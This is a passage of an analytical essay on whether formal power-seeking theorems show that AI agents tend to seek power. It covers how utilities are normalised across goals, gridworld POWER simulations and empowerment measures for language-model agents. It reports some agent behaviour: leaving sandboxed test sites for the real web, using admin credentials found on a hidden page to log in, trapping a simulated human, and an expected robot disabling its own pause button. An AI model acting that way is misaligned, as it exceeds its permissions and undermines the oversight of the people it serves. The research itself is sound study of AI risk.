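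Thorstad presents this as a dilemma for anyone who infers danger from the theorems. They can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then designers could easily remedy the danger by teaching agents about Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second answer, but he thinks it abandons the way of counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

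His objection concerns the count, but the size of the gain is also at stake. Suppose Dreamland has 100 states, the agent can stay in any of them, and the alternative is the room on the right with its two states. Let every reward be a standard normal draw. The two rewards in the room are independent, but each reward in Dreamland is partly shared with the others:

reward = √ρ × (shared draw) + √(1−ρ) × (the state's own draw).

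Here ρ is the correlation between any two of Dreamland's rewards. The shared part of these rewards averages zero, and the agent's choice of state affects only the rest. The average highest reward in Dreamland is therefore √(1−ρ) times what it would be with independent rewards. The figures below are for a very patient agent.

| Correlation within Dreamland | Average gain from Dreamland over the room | Share of goals favouring Dreamland |
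|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.94 | 98% |
| 0.9 | +0.23 | 57% |
| 0.95 | 0.00 | 50% |
| 0.99 | −0.31 | 41% |
| 1 | −0.56 | 33% |

At a correlation of 1, Dreamland is equivalent to shutdown, and its 100 states add nothing over a single one. At 0.99, the best of the 100 is still worth about a quarter of a standard deviation more, on average, than a single state. If agents have even slight preferences among Dreamland's states, a large enough Dreamland retains some appeal.

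The share in the table falls along with the gain because it is computed under a distribution that includes the correlation, whereas a count over an orbit leaves it out. For example, a goal might value every state in Dreamland at 0.5 and the two states in the room at 0.9 and 0.3. Its orbit has 102 × 101 = 10,302 members, one for each way of placing the 0.9 and the 0.3. Dreamland is better whenever the 0.9 lands inside it, which happens in 98% of members (100 out of every 102). The average gain from Dreamland over the orbit is 0.38. But only two of the 10,302 members value all of Dreamland's states alike, and both favour the room by 0.4.

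The orbit count gives this result because it includes thousands of goals for which one way of counting sheep is far better or worse than the other 99. In the early version of the paper, Turner and colleagues assumed IID rewards and wrote that they could not prove much of interest without this assumption, since a sufficiently tailored distribution could favour any action. The orbit theorems don't need the assumption, but giving every permutation the same weight still treats all states as interchangeable, so it ignores correlations confined to one region.

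Thorstad makes the same complaint about moral choices. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If his options also include blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, most permutations of his values favour a crime, and adding more crimes would make that majority larger. But he was never likely to have those permuted values. The crimes are all wrong, and whatever led him to disvalue one probably led him to disvalue the others.

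### What a defender can reply

The theorems do not have to cover every permutation. Turner's thesis extends them to a restricted set of goals that someone considers plausible, provided the permutations used in the proof turn plausible goals into other plausible goals. Suppose a goal counts as plausible only if it values all of Dreamland's states equally. Swapping the reward of one dream state with that of a state in the room then produces an implausible goal, so the proof fails and the theorem favours neither Dreamland nor the room.

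A defender can recover a result by redrawing the model. If no plausible goal distinguishes between the states in Dreamland, they should be a single state with a single reward. Dreamland then has one option and the room has two, so the familiar swap puts at least 2/3 of each orbit on the room's side (counting ties in its favour). This seems a reasonable answer to Thorstad's dilemma. But counting works only after we have grouped together the states that agents would value alike, and the theorem doesn't provide that grouping.

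Turner and colleagues have another reply, which doesn't require counting. They observe that a deactivated agent can't earn reward for tasks people care about, such as cleaning rooms, making coffee and creating a vaccine for a deadly virus. An agent counting sheep in Dreamland can't either. If an agent gets 1 for every step on which it makes coffee and 0 otherwise, Dreamland is worth nothing to it, however many states Dreamland has, and staying out is worth up to 1 per step. Because we have looked at a particular goal, we know the size of the gain as well as its direction. The gain is large because the reward never runs out. An agent that wanted to make one cup of coffee could make it and then go to Dreamland without losing any reward.

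They say only that they suspect power-seeking is optimal for most plausible goals, and three examples aren't enough to confirm or refute that. Thorstad's other option is that agents really do prefer Dreamland. A defender could answer that such an agent would be safe but useless, so its designers would have good reason to train the preference away.

Merging similar states can also weaken the defender's argument, because it applies equally to the options that power provides. In his thesis, Turner compares the end states an agent could reach with $1,000 and two months with those it could reach with $1,000,000 and two years. The second set should be much larger, so he speculates that optimal policies tend to seek nearly all available resources. But many of the additional end states may differ only in ways that a given agent ignores. If the smaller budget is enough to prove a theorem, an agent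 that wants only that proof would value most of the additional end states about equally. An agent that wants as many proofs as possible would gain a great deal from the extra money, because the larger set contains outcomes far better than any in the smaller one.

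## Putting different goals on one scale

Averaging gains across different goals requires a common unit. Suppose two goals are equally likely. One gains 0.4 from power and the other loses 0.1, so the average gain is +0.15. If we multiply all the values of the second goal by ten, it loses 1 and the average becomes −0.3. The average has changed sign, even though no agent would act differently and power still helps half of the goals.

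John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences between gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions, some utility function represents them, meaning that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Multiplying that function by a positive number, or adding a constant, gives another function that represents the same preferences, so we are free to do either. A gain is the difference between the values of two positions, so the constant cancels but the multiplier doesn't. The agent's preferences therefore determine the sign of a gain and the ratio between two of that agent's gains, but two agents' preferences don't determine the ratio between their gains.

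Economists faced this problem when they tried to compare people, and later philosophers did when they tried to weigh moral theories against each other. In an example from Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord's *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, we can't tell from Alice's utilities for coffee and tea and Bob's for beer and vodka whose preference is stronger.

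Reward functions can be rescaled in the same way. The earlier averages for candy and waiting used raw rewards between 0 and 1. As a result, a goal with rewards of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 for the three treats got a fiftieth of the weight of a goal with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, although agents with these two goals would make the same choice between any two gambles over the treats.

### The zero-one rule

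The simplest remedy is to set every goal's worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1. This assumes that the difference between best and worst matters equally to every agent. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that no other comparison is possible if utility represents only the strength of preferences. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject this claim because other rules use the same information.

For a very patient agent in the candy example, the gain from waiting, averaged over an orbit, is a third of the difference between the highest and lowest rewards. If the three treats are the only outcomes, the zero-one rule makes this difference 1 for every goal, so the average gain is 1/3. The average is 1/3 whether the rewards were drawn from between 0 and 1, where the raw average was 1/6, or from between 0.50 and 0.51, where it was 1/600, because the rule treats the narrower range as a change of units.

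The rule's weakness is that unreachable outcomes affect the result. For example, the agent that values candy at 0.2, chocolate at 0.9 and the hug at 0.4 might fail in an attempt to wait and end up with nothing, which it values at 0. Waiting successfully gains it 0.7, or 78% of its range. If we add a paradise that the agent values at 90 but that no action leads to, the same gain is 0.8% of the range. If adding paradise makes every goal's range a hundred times as wide, every measured gain shrinks to a hundredth of what it was, even though no agent's choices change.

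Ordinary states also have this effect, but it is milder. Suppose the environment contains another 997 states that the agent can't reach, each with its own uniform reward. Under the zero-one rule, the average gain from waiting falls from 1/3 to about 1/6, because 1,000 uniform draws nearly always span almost the whole interval from 0 to 1, while three draws span half of it on average. The average gain without normalisation is also 1/6. So in a large environment with uniform IID rewards, averaging raw values gives nearly the same result as applying the zero-one rule over all states, including the unreachable ones.

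### Counting only what the agent can reach

We could instead set the best and worst outcomes *within reach* to 1 and 0, so that the unreachable paradise no longer affects the scale. Ted Lockhart proposed a rule like this for moral theories, treating the best available option as equally good according to each theory, and the worst as equally bad. Turner's proportional regret measures a single agent's losses on the same scale.

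This rule assumes that every agent has equally much at stake in every decision, which is strange when the aim is to measure how much is at stake. Suppose the choice is between two positions, A and B, that allow no further choices. For every agent that isn't indifferent, the preferred position then gets 1 and the other gets 0, so the gain from having A rather than B is either +1 or −1. The average gain is the share of goals that favour A minus the share that favour B, regardless of how large each gain was before rescaling.

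Normalising goals separately within each decision can produce cyclic preferences, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove this for every rule that normalises this way and uses only statistical properties such as the range or the variance. Their example uses three moral theories, but it works equally well with goals.

| Goal | Share of agents | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
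|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second | 30% | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Third | 30% | 1 | 2 | 0 |

If only A and B are available, 70% of agents prefer B, so B has the higher normalised average. If only B and C are available, 70% prefer C. But if only A and C are available, 60% prefer A. If these averages measured power, B would give more power than A, C more than B, and A more than C.

For this reason, and because some decisions do seem to matter more to one theory than to another, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to normalise over all the decisions an agent might face. *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), by two of them (MacAskill and Ord) and Bykvist, tentatively favours normalising over only the options in a given decision. Its main practical argument is that people can compare the options in front of them but don't know where an option ranks among all conceivable options. The book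 also replies that if two theories really are incomparable, there is no fact about which has more at stake in a decision.

That reply makes sense for someone deciding what to do, but it is less useful for finding out whether agents gain more from one kind of power than from another. A rule that resets the scale for every decision gives no way to compare the two gains, even for the same agent.

### Equal variance

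A wide range can come from a few extreme outcomes that have little to do with most choices. For example, one goal might value half of 100 outcomes at 0 and half at 1, while another values one outcome at 0, one at 1 and the other 98 at 0.5. The zero-one rule gives both goals the same scale, although an agent with the second goal is indifferent among 98 of the outcomes.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use a similar contrast against the rule. Their character Sophie has 1% credence in a theory that forbids all lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony. She could save her family by lying to a murderer at her door. The zero-one rule over all outcomes makes the lie as bad for the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are for the utilitarian one. Under this rule, she mustn't lie, even if her credence in the absolutist theory were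 only 0.000001%.

They propose dividing each theory's values by their standard deviation instead, which gives every theory the same variance. The standard deviation is 0.5 for the goal with two clusters and about 0.07 for the goal with two outliers, so a gain of 0.1 counts as 0.2 for the first and about 1.4 for the second.

Amartya Sen and Andrew Sepielli had both called the zero-one rule arbitrary because there are alternatives to it. Sepielli asked why we shouldn't equalise the distance from the mean to the maximum, and Sen's suggestion amounts to equalising the distance from the minimum to the mean. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that both alternatives are biased. If we turn a theory upside down, so that its few terrible outcomes become a few wonderful ones, both alternatives change how much the theory counts, while the zero-one rule and equal variance leave its weight the same.

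Their more formal case for equal variance rests on the idea that theories with equal credence should have equal influence on decisions. One way to make this precise is to treat a theory's values as the coordinates of a point. Theories that are indifferent among all outcomes lie on a line, and a theory has more influence the further it is from that line. If we measure straight-line distance, equal influence means equal variance. But if we measure distance by the largest difference in any one coordinate, equal influence gives the zero-one rule instead, so the argument depends on which distance measure we choose.

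Another argument borrows from the study of voting. Suppose we slightly increase our credence in one theory without knowing what the others recommend. Only equal variance makes the expected improvement in our decisions, by that theory's standards, the same for every theory. If we instead equalize just the chance of changing a decision, we get a different rule, based on the average difference between pairs of options.

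The case is weaker for an average over goals, because an analyst who averages gains isn't acting on behalf of the goals and has no duty to give them equal influence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether equal influence shows how theories really compare. Stuart Armstrong, who worked on the problem with them, wrote in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that the work had "in a certain sense" failed, because they had found no rule that was clearly best. He also notes that a rule can't be independent of irrelevant alternatives if it never chooses an option that is worse for some goals and better for none, and never lets a single goal dictate the result. Any such rule will therefore have something like the paradise problem in some cases.

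Another problem, specific to equal variance, is that splitting one outcome into two near-identical ones changes the variance. *Moral Uncertainty* discusses this at length. In the Dreamland example, one goal valued every state in Dreamland at 0.5 and the two states in the room at 0.9 and 0.3, so it gained 0.4 from the room. If Dreamland is a single state, this gain is 1.6 standard deviations. If Dreamland has 100 states, the same gain is 9.0 standard deviations, because most outcomes now have the same value, which makes the standard deviation much smaller.

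The book solves this by giving each outcome a weight. If we split an outcome into smaller ones, its weight is divided among them. Weights also help with paradise. If paradise has a weight of one in a million, the 0.7 gain of the agent that likes chocolate best falls only from 2.09 standard deviations to 2.02. A goal with no best outcome, such as creating as many happy people as possible, has no range, but it can still have a variance if extreme outcomes have low enough weights. But somebody must choose the weights, which serve the same purpose as the grouping of similar states that the orbit theorems left open.

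### Comparing risks instead

Break-even risk needs no common unit, because it doesn't change when an agent's values are rescaled. The table applies all four rules to the agent that likes chocolate best, weighting all outcomes equally if a rule needs weights.

| Rule | Size of the gain from waiting | After adding the unreachable paradise |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-one over all outcomes | 0.78 | 0.008 |
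| Zero-one over reachable outcomes | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Equal variance | 2.09 | 0.02 |
| Break-even risk of getting nothing | 78% | 78% |

The break-even risk matches the figure on the zero-to-one scale because getting nothing is this agent's worst outcome and getting chocolate is its best. If the bad outcome were something else, the two numbers would differ.

Once we have each goal's break-even risk, we don't need to average anything. We can ask what share of goals would accept a given risk, and that is a count, like any other share. In the candy example with uniform rewards, and with "nothing" at 0 for every goal, a very patient agent waits if (1 − p) times the better of chocolate and the hug exceeds candy. This holds for

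share = (2/3) × (1 − p),

so 60% of goals would accept a 10% risk of getting nothing.

This also explains how to interpret treats whose rewards all lie between 0.50 and 0.51. If "nothing" is worth 0.50, only the units have shrunk, and 60% of goals still accept the 10% risk. If "nothing" is worth 0, the agents really do care less about waiting, and no goal accepts even a 2% risk, because an agent could gain at most 0.01 and would risk losing at least 0.50.

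The drawback of break-even risk is that it depends on which bad outcome we choose. A single outcome such as shutdown may not be bad for every goal, and an agent that likes being off would accept the risk for reasons unrelated to power. If we use each goal's own worst outcome instead, an extremely bad outcome that could never happen lowers every break-even risk, much as the paradise shrank every gain. Break-even risk still seems the best of the four for judging how an agent will act, because we can usually name a dangerous outcome that the agent could bring about by failing, and the agent itself has to weigh that outcome.

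### Easy and hard to please

Even with a common scale, the average depends on which goals we include. Tarsney shows this by placing only weak conditions on the distribution of a random agent's utilities. The distribution must treat all outcomes alike and give some probability to every region of possible utility functions, however small. It must also give zero probability to agents that are indifferent between all outcomes. The utilities needn't be uniform or independent.

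His Proposition 5 says that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict choices under all such distributions. For ten outcomes, the proof works as follows. At one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and then faces equal chances of the other nine. At the other, it can boost one outcome to a probability of 1/4, leaving 1/12 for each of the rest. Two kinds of agent get these expected utilities:

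| Agent | Ruling one out | Boosting one |
|---|---|---|
| Values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 0.917 |
| Values one outcome at 1 and nine at 0 | 0.111 | 0.25 |

The agent that is easy to please wants protection against the one outcome it dislikes, while the agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the only outcome it likes. A distribution can treat all outcomes alike and still consist almost entirely of one kind of agent. Depending on which kind that is, a random agent may be nearly certain to choose one position or the other. No ranking of the two positions, even a tie, therefore holds for every distribution.

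Tarsney considers one numerical measure of power that this excludes. It takes the highest probability the agent could give each set of outcomes and averages these probabilities over all the sets. In the example with ten outcomes, boosting scores 0.583 and ruling out scores 0.555. Boosting gives more power by this measure, but every agent that is easy to please would choose to rule out an outcome.

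Normalisation can't fix this, because the two kinds of goal are already on the same scale, running from 0 to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3. An agent that is easy to please gains 1/12 from ruling out, and one that is hard to please loses 5/36. Ruling out is therefore better for most agents once more than 50% are easy to please, but its average gain is positive only if more than 62.5% are. Equalising the distance from the mean to the maximum instead, as Sepielli suggested, lowers the 62.5% threshold to 15.6%, while Sen's alternative raises it to 93.75%.

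Once we pick a particular distribution, we can calculate both the share and the average gain in Tarsney's example. Let M be the agent's highest utility, m its lowest, and T the total of the other eight. Ruling out the worst outcome gives (T + M)/9, and boosting the best gives (T + m + 3M)/12. Boosting is better when

T < 5M + 3m,

or in other words, when the eight middle outcomes lie on average less than five-eighths of the way from worst to best. With independent uniform utilities, this is true of about 89% of agents, and the average gain from boosting is 1/44, or 0.023. So a strong majority and a small average gain both favour boosting, but only because the uniform distribution contains few agents that are very easy to please.

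Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. For an agent that could gain it, the sign of the gain no longer depends on the distribution, because no agent can do better than its favourite outcome. The size of the gain still varies. Compared with equal chances of all ten outcomes, absolute power is worth 0.1 to the agent that is easy to please and 0.9 to the one that is hard to please. Sepielli's alternative would set both gains to 1, since it gives every agent the same distance from the mean to the maximum, which is exactly what absolute power is worth compared with a random outcome. Using it here would therefore assume an answer to the question of how much different goals gain from power.

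### Where the distribution comes from

Turner and colleagues defend the usual choice, uniform IID rewards, on the grounds that it has maximum entropy, which roughly means that it assumes the least about the agent. But this holds for rewards between 0 and 1, and choosing that interval already sets a scale.

Turner and colleagues also warn that POWER is sensitive to the distribution over goals. If the distribution contains only the goal of being in the shutdown state, shutdown has the most POWER of any state. The forum post *Categorical-measure-theoretic approach to optimal policies tending to seek power* mainly criticizes average optimal value for this sensitivity. Turner and colleagues respond with results that hold for "most" distributions, in the same sense as for goals. The post objects that "most" ought to refer to some reasonable, broad prior over distributions. Either reading is defensible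 when we only want to know which of two states has more POWER. To measure how much more, we have to pick a distribution anyway, since counting orbits doesn't provide one.

A popular alternative gives simpler goals more weight. Suppose a goal's probability halves with each extra bit in its shortest description, and swapping the rewards of two states adds ten bits. The swapped goal is then 1/1,024 as likely as the original. In the candy example, one goal lost 0.3 by waiting and its swapped version gained 0.5. With equal weights, the pair's average gain is 0.1, but with these weights it is about −0.3. The swap no longer guarantees that the average gain is at least zero, so whether goals gain from power on average depends on whether the simplest ones do.

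Weighting goals by simplicity also makes normalisation more important. A reward of 10^100 takes only a few characters to write down, so its probability under this weighting is far greater than one in 10^100. Unless we limit or rescale the rewards, a few simple goals with enormous rewards can dominate the average, or even make it infinite.

For a trained system, we would ideally use the goals that its training makes likely. Krakovna and Kramar move towards this by considering only goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training. But we can't infer a goal's scale from that behaviour, because multiplying a reward function by any positive number leaves the same behaviour optimal. We may be able to infer more about the goal's shape. A task that accepts any of a thousand working programs seems more likely to produce agents with easily satisfied goals than a task that rewards only a record score.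 This is a guess, and a system might learn something quite different from the reward it received.

The shape of an agent's utility distribution matters beyond the two extremes in the proof. Tarsney expects agents whose utilities cluster tightly, with a few outliers, to want influence over those outliers. He expects agents whose utilities cluster near 0 and 1 to mainly want to secure an outcome in the upper group, without caring much which one. He concludes that claims about how much more likely a random agent is to choose power will in general need precise assumptions about the distribution of its utilities. Claims about the average gain need these assumptions too, along with a rule for comparing utilities between agents.

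## Power computed in simulated environments

In a small environment, a computer can work out optimal values for thousands of goals and average them. Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, the last of three linked posts, did this at the company Gladstone AI to map POWER over gridworlds. The procedure has three steps:

1. Draw a goal by giving every state a random reward between 0 and 1.
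2. Calculate each state's optimal value for that goal, with POWER's two corrections.
3. Repeat for many goals, average the results for each state, and colour the map accordingly.

### One agent in a maze

Their main example is a 7×7 maze with 31 open cells. At each step, the agent moves to a neighbouring cell or stays where it is. At a discount rate of 0.01, POWER is highest at the junctions. An agent this short-sighted gets little more than the best reward within one step, so the n/(n+1) formula approximately applies. The agent can reach two cells from a dead end (by staying or going back), three from a corridor and four from a three-way junction, which gives POWER of about 0.67, 0.75 and 0.80.

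At a discount rate of 0.99, the peak moves to a few cells near the centre of the maze, which are not very far from any other cell. Harris and Suo describe this as instrumental value becoming more concentrated. Fewer cells stand out, but their POWER is only slightly higher than that of the others. The agent can undo any move in this maze, so by the limit on reversible moves, the POWER of neighbouring cells differs by at most 0.01, and that of cells ten steps apart by at most 0.096. As the discount rate approaches 1, every cell's POWER approaches 31/32, because the agent can reach its highest-reward cell from anywhere. Each map runs from blue for its lowest value to yellow for its highest, so the colours alone don't show how small the differences are.

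### A human and an AI in the same maze

With two agents, the value of a position to one depends on what the other does. Assuming that both play an equilibrium may not determine this value, because a game can have several equilibria with different values. Harris and Suo avoid this problem by having the agents learn in turn. The first agent, which represents a human, learns the best policy for each of its sampled goals while the second agent moves at random. Harris and Suo then freeze the human's policies, and the second agent, which represents an AI, learns the best response to each one for its own goal. This order reflects their assumption that a powerful AI would learn so much faster than people that they would seem to stand still by comparison.

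A state is now a pair of positions, and there are 31 × 31 = 961 of them if the agents can share a cell. The AI's POWER is the average value it gets from its optimal policy. The human's POWER is the average value the human gets from its old policy after the AI has adapted to that policy. Like Turner's version of POWER for suboptimal agents, the human's POWER depends on what the human would do as well as on what the position allows.

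Harris and Suo draw the two agents' goals from a joint distribution, which lets them choose how closely the goals are related. If the agents always have the same goal, they have equal POWER in each state. If the goals are independent, the agents' POWER values can still be negatively correlated. In the maze, at a discount rate of 0.1, the correlation is −0.54. Harris and Suo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default".

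The correlation takes size into account, because it is computed from average values and not from a count of goals. States that are worth more to the AI tend to be worth less to the human. But a correlation has no unit, and it would still be −0.54 if the human's POWER varied by only a thousandth as much, so we need the POWER values themselves to see how much the human loses. The human's POWER is 0.680 when the AI stands in a corridor, and 0.653 when the human is in the same place but the AI stands at a junction. The human therefore loses 0.027 per step, or about 4%, when the AI is in the better position.

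### Where the negative correlation comes from

A simplified calculation, in which the human has four moves and both agents care only about the next step, gives nearly the same numbers. Each pair of positions has its own independent reward for each agent, so whenever the AI moves, the rewards of all the human's cells change. The human learned its policy against an AI that moved at random, so it picks the move with the best average reward over everything the AI might do. If the AI has k moves, the human chooses among averages of k independent rewards, and these averages lie closer to 1/2 as k grows. The AI knows what the human will do, so it takes the best of k independent rewards.

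| Where the AI stands | AI's moves | AI's POWER | Human's POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 2 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Corridor | 3 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Junction | 4 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

The human's figures for the corridor and the junction are close to the 0.680 and 0.653 that Harris and Suo computed. The table also shows why, as they found, the AI's POWER hardly depends on where the human stands.

The calculation relies on two features of the model. First, the human can't adapt. If it could see where the AI was about to go, it would get the best of four draws, or 0.80, in every row. Second, each agent's reward depends on both positions. If it depended only on the agent's own position, the AI could not affect the human, since they can pass through each other, and the correlation over the 961 states would be zero.

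Harris and Suo mention in a footnote that the agents interact by changing each other's rewards, but they don't say how much of the correlation this accounts for. The experiment can't be evidence that people care about what a powerful AI does or that they are slow to adapt to it, because it assumes both. In the real world, people do care, and they may well be slow to adapt.

### Blocking the exit

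In a second set of experiments, the agents could not occupy the same cell, which leaves 930 states. The goals were still independent.

| Discount rate | Correlation when agents can share a cell | Correlation when they can't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

For short-sighted agents, the new rule makes the conflict milder. Both agents have more POWER when they are apart, because they get in each other's way when they are adjacent. The human's POWER is now 0.640 when the AI is in the corridor, right beside the human, and 0.651 when the AI is at the junction.

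For patient agents, the rule makes the conflict worse. The maze has a dead-end corridor at its upper right, and the AI's POWER is highest when the human is inside it and the AI is two steps from being able to block the way out. The human's POWER is much lower in these states. Harris and Suo report anecdotally that this pattern appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above a discount rate of 0.9. An AI that cared only about its own position would probably benefit much less from trapping the human, so the result again depends on how the researchers assign rewards.

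These maps show the average value of a position over the sampled goals, but not how many of those goals would lead the AI to go there or whether it would block the exit once it arrived. As the choice between college and a trade showed, a state can have high POWER even when most goals are better served by going elsewhere.

Harris and Suo ran hundreds of experiments but described only a few, and they say their conclusions rest on examples rather than a systematic study. They used uniform IID rewards throughout and suggest trying sparser rewards or rewards that follow a power law. In early tests, the results depended fairly strongly on how the AI behaves while the human is learning.

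### Estimates for language-model agents

Nobody can list every state of the web and compute optimal values for thousands of goals. Those values would also be of little use for measuring the power of an agent that can't find the best policy. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes between what is possible in an environment, what an agent believes is possible, and what it can actually do, and argues that a measure of empowerment should ideally capture the last.

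Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, try to measure something close to this from records of an agent's behaviour. They use *effective* empowerment, the information that the agent's own actions carry about a later state, instead of the channel capacity that defines ordinary empowerment. Their method, EELMA, converts text observations and actions into lists of numbers and trains a network to match earlier moments with later ones. It does this once with the agent's action and once without it, and the difference in how well the moments match estimates how much the action mattered. In two small games where the researchers could calculate the true values, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with them.

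Effective empowerment often rises and falls with success. When the researchers removed the instruction to reason step by step, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They also tested four models on WebArena, a benchmark that uses copies of real websites. In three of its four areas, the rank correlation between empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94. The fourth, online shopping, showed no clear relationship, perhaps because those tasks depend more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site. With all four areas pooled, the correlation was 0.39.

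Some agents got high empowerment scores by doing useless things. One model left the test sites for the real web in 40% of its runs on Reddit tasks, which raised its empowerment but didn't complete the tasks. In the retail part of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, smaller models made different invalid requests and got different error messages back. The method counted this as influence, so the weaker models scored higher.

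In a test closer to power-seeking, an agent had to find an administrator's username and password on a hidden page and log in. One version of GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. The true quantity can't be negative, so part of that gap is estimation error. Song and colleagues suggest using such scores to spot agents that are gaining access to more than they should. That seems reasonable, but the scores don't measure how much the agent gains. A password that opens many pages doesn't help an agent whose goal is to read a public one. Song and colleagues make a similar point, that one strong job offer can be better than several poor ones.

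The estimator doesn't take the agents' goals as input, but the goals still affect the result. An action can't carry more information than there is uncertainty about which action the agent will take. An agent that always does the same thing in a given situation therefore has an effective empowerment of zero there, however much its action achieves. The researchers gave the agents many different tasks, which made the agents' actions vary. With a single task, a perfectly reliable agent could score lower than one that acts erratically.

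### Estimates of human power

Other researchers measure the power of people affected by an AI system. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) train an assistant in gridworlds to increase one simulated person's effective empowerment, then measure how much empowerment a bystander loses. The loss is the bystander's total discounted empowerment with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random, minus its total with the trained assistant.

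The loss is measured in bits, but the main result is the share of randomly generated grids in which the bystander lost any empowerment, which ranged from 27% to 96% depending on the conditions. The paper's theorem gives conditions under which the loss is above zero, and its proof also gives a lower bound on the loss. Suppose the trained assistant takes harmful actions more often than the reference assistant does, by a discounted total of η. If each such action reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least δ, and the bystander gains at most ε elsewhere, the loss is at least ηδ − ε.

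*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) estimates an upper limit on the effective empowerment of a person writing text. The limit is the uncertainty about what the person will write next, estimated by using a language model in place of the person. The assistant learns to write the predictable parts and leave the rest to the person. If the model is 99% sure of the next words, the person gains less than about 0.1 bits of influence by writing them. High uncertainty doesn't guarantee high influence, since a choice between two synonyms can be hard to predict and make no difference.

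Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, use goals instead of information. A goal in their model is an event the person might want to bring about, and the person's power is

W = log₂ (sum over goals of (probability of attaining the goal)^ζ),

with ζ = 2 in their experiment. Someone who can bring about any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits. Choosing between two certain outcomes gives 1 bit. Choosing between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, gives log₂ (4 × 1/4) = 0 bits, because squaring the probabilities favours reliable control.

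The formula allows for human error, so extra options can reduce power. If a robot can offer any number of options that each fulfil a different goal, the best number is roughly

(e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1),

where β measures how reliably the person picks the right one. At β = 3 and ζ = 2, this is about 19 options. The person then picks correctly 53% of the time and has 2.4 bits of power. With 100 options, the person picks correctly 17% of the time and has only 1.5 bits.

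This measure is closer to a count of reachable outcomes than to a gain for a goal. Every goal is worth 1 if the person attains it and 0 if not, which in effect builds in the zero-one rule. Heitzig and Potham want this because it stops goals with enormous utilities from dominating the sum. But it also means that losing what a person cares about most counts for no more than losing something trivial.

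Before a final transformation, the robot's reward for a person who can attain n goals for certain is −1/n, so it doesn't maximise the bits directly. POWER with uniform rewards is 1 − 1/(n+1), which has almost the same shape, and in both measures the first few options matter far more than later ones. Giving more options to someone who already has two therefore can't make up for reducing another person's options from two to one.

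Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in one small grid, where a locked door separated a simulated human from part of the grid. A robot didn't know which cell the human wanted to reach. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. From their analysis of other situations, however, they expect that a robot that considers itself very empowering might disable its own pause button.

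Measuring information rather than goals can change which position looks best. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* compares empowerment with a version of Heitzig and Potham's measure in random one-step environments. The scores are correlated, but the same state ranks best on both measures only about half the time. The paper also considers how much an outcome reveals about the goal behind it. Suppose four buttons each fulfil one of four goals, and someone rewires them so that every label is wrong. If the person keeps trusting the labels, they never get what they want, but an observer can still work out their goal from the outcome, so the outcome still carries 2 bits of information about the goal.

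All of these measures concern what people are able to do. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for disempowerment in real conversations with AI assistants, defines it by outcomes instead. An assistant that substitutes its own value judgements for the user's can disempower them in this sense without reducing their capacities, so a comparison of the user's attainable values before and after the conversation could show no loss.

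## When power has a price

Most of the comparisons so far let the agent take the more powerful position without giving anything up. Outside such models, the agent usually has to give up reward, wait, risk failure or do things it dislikes to gain power. It will do so only if it gains more than it loses, so the share of goals that favour taking power can be much smaller when doing so requires a sacrifice.

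### The gain curve for many options

Suppose the less powerful position leads to a single end state, and the more powerful one leads to a choice among n others. All rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the agent is very patient, and the more powerful position costs it c per step. If the single end state has a reward of x, the agent pays when the best of the n rewards exceeds x + c, which happens with probability 1 − (x + c)ⁿ. Averaging this over x, as in the earlier calculation for candy and waiting (where n was 2), gives

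share of goals with a gain above c = n/(n+1) − c + c^(n+1)/(n+1).

| End states that power offers | c = 0 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.25 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 57% | 42% | 21% | 6% |
| 10 | 91% | 81% | 66% | 41% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 90% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 10^53 | almost 100% | 90% | 75% | 50% | 25% |

With a price of zero, going from 10 options to 10^53 raises the odds in favour of power from 10 to 1 to 10^53 to 1. With a price of half the reward range, the same increase raises the share of goals that favour power only from 41% to 50%. The best of 10^53 rewards is almost exactly 1, so the gain from power is about 1 − x, where x is the reward without it. This gain exceeds the price c for a fraction 1 − c of goals, so the odds can't rise above (1 − c)/c, however many options the agent has. A price of just 0.01 limits them to 99 to 1. The odds grow in proportion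 to the number of options, as Turner describes, only when the price is zero.

The limit of 1 − c depends on the reward of the single end state, because the agent gives up that reward. Changing the distribution of rewards while keeping the 10^53 options gives very different shares.

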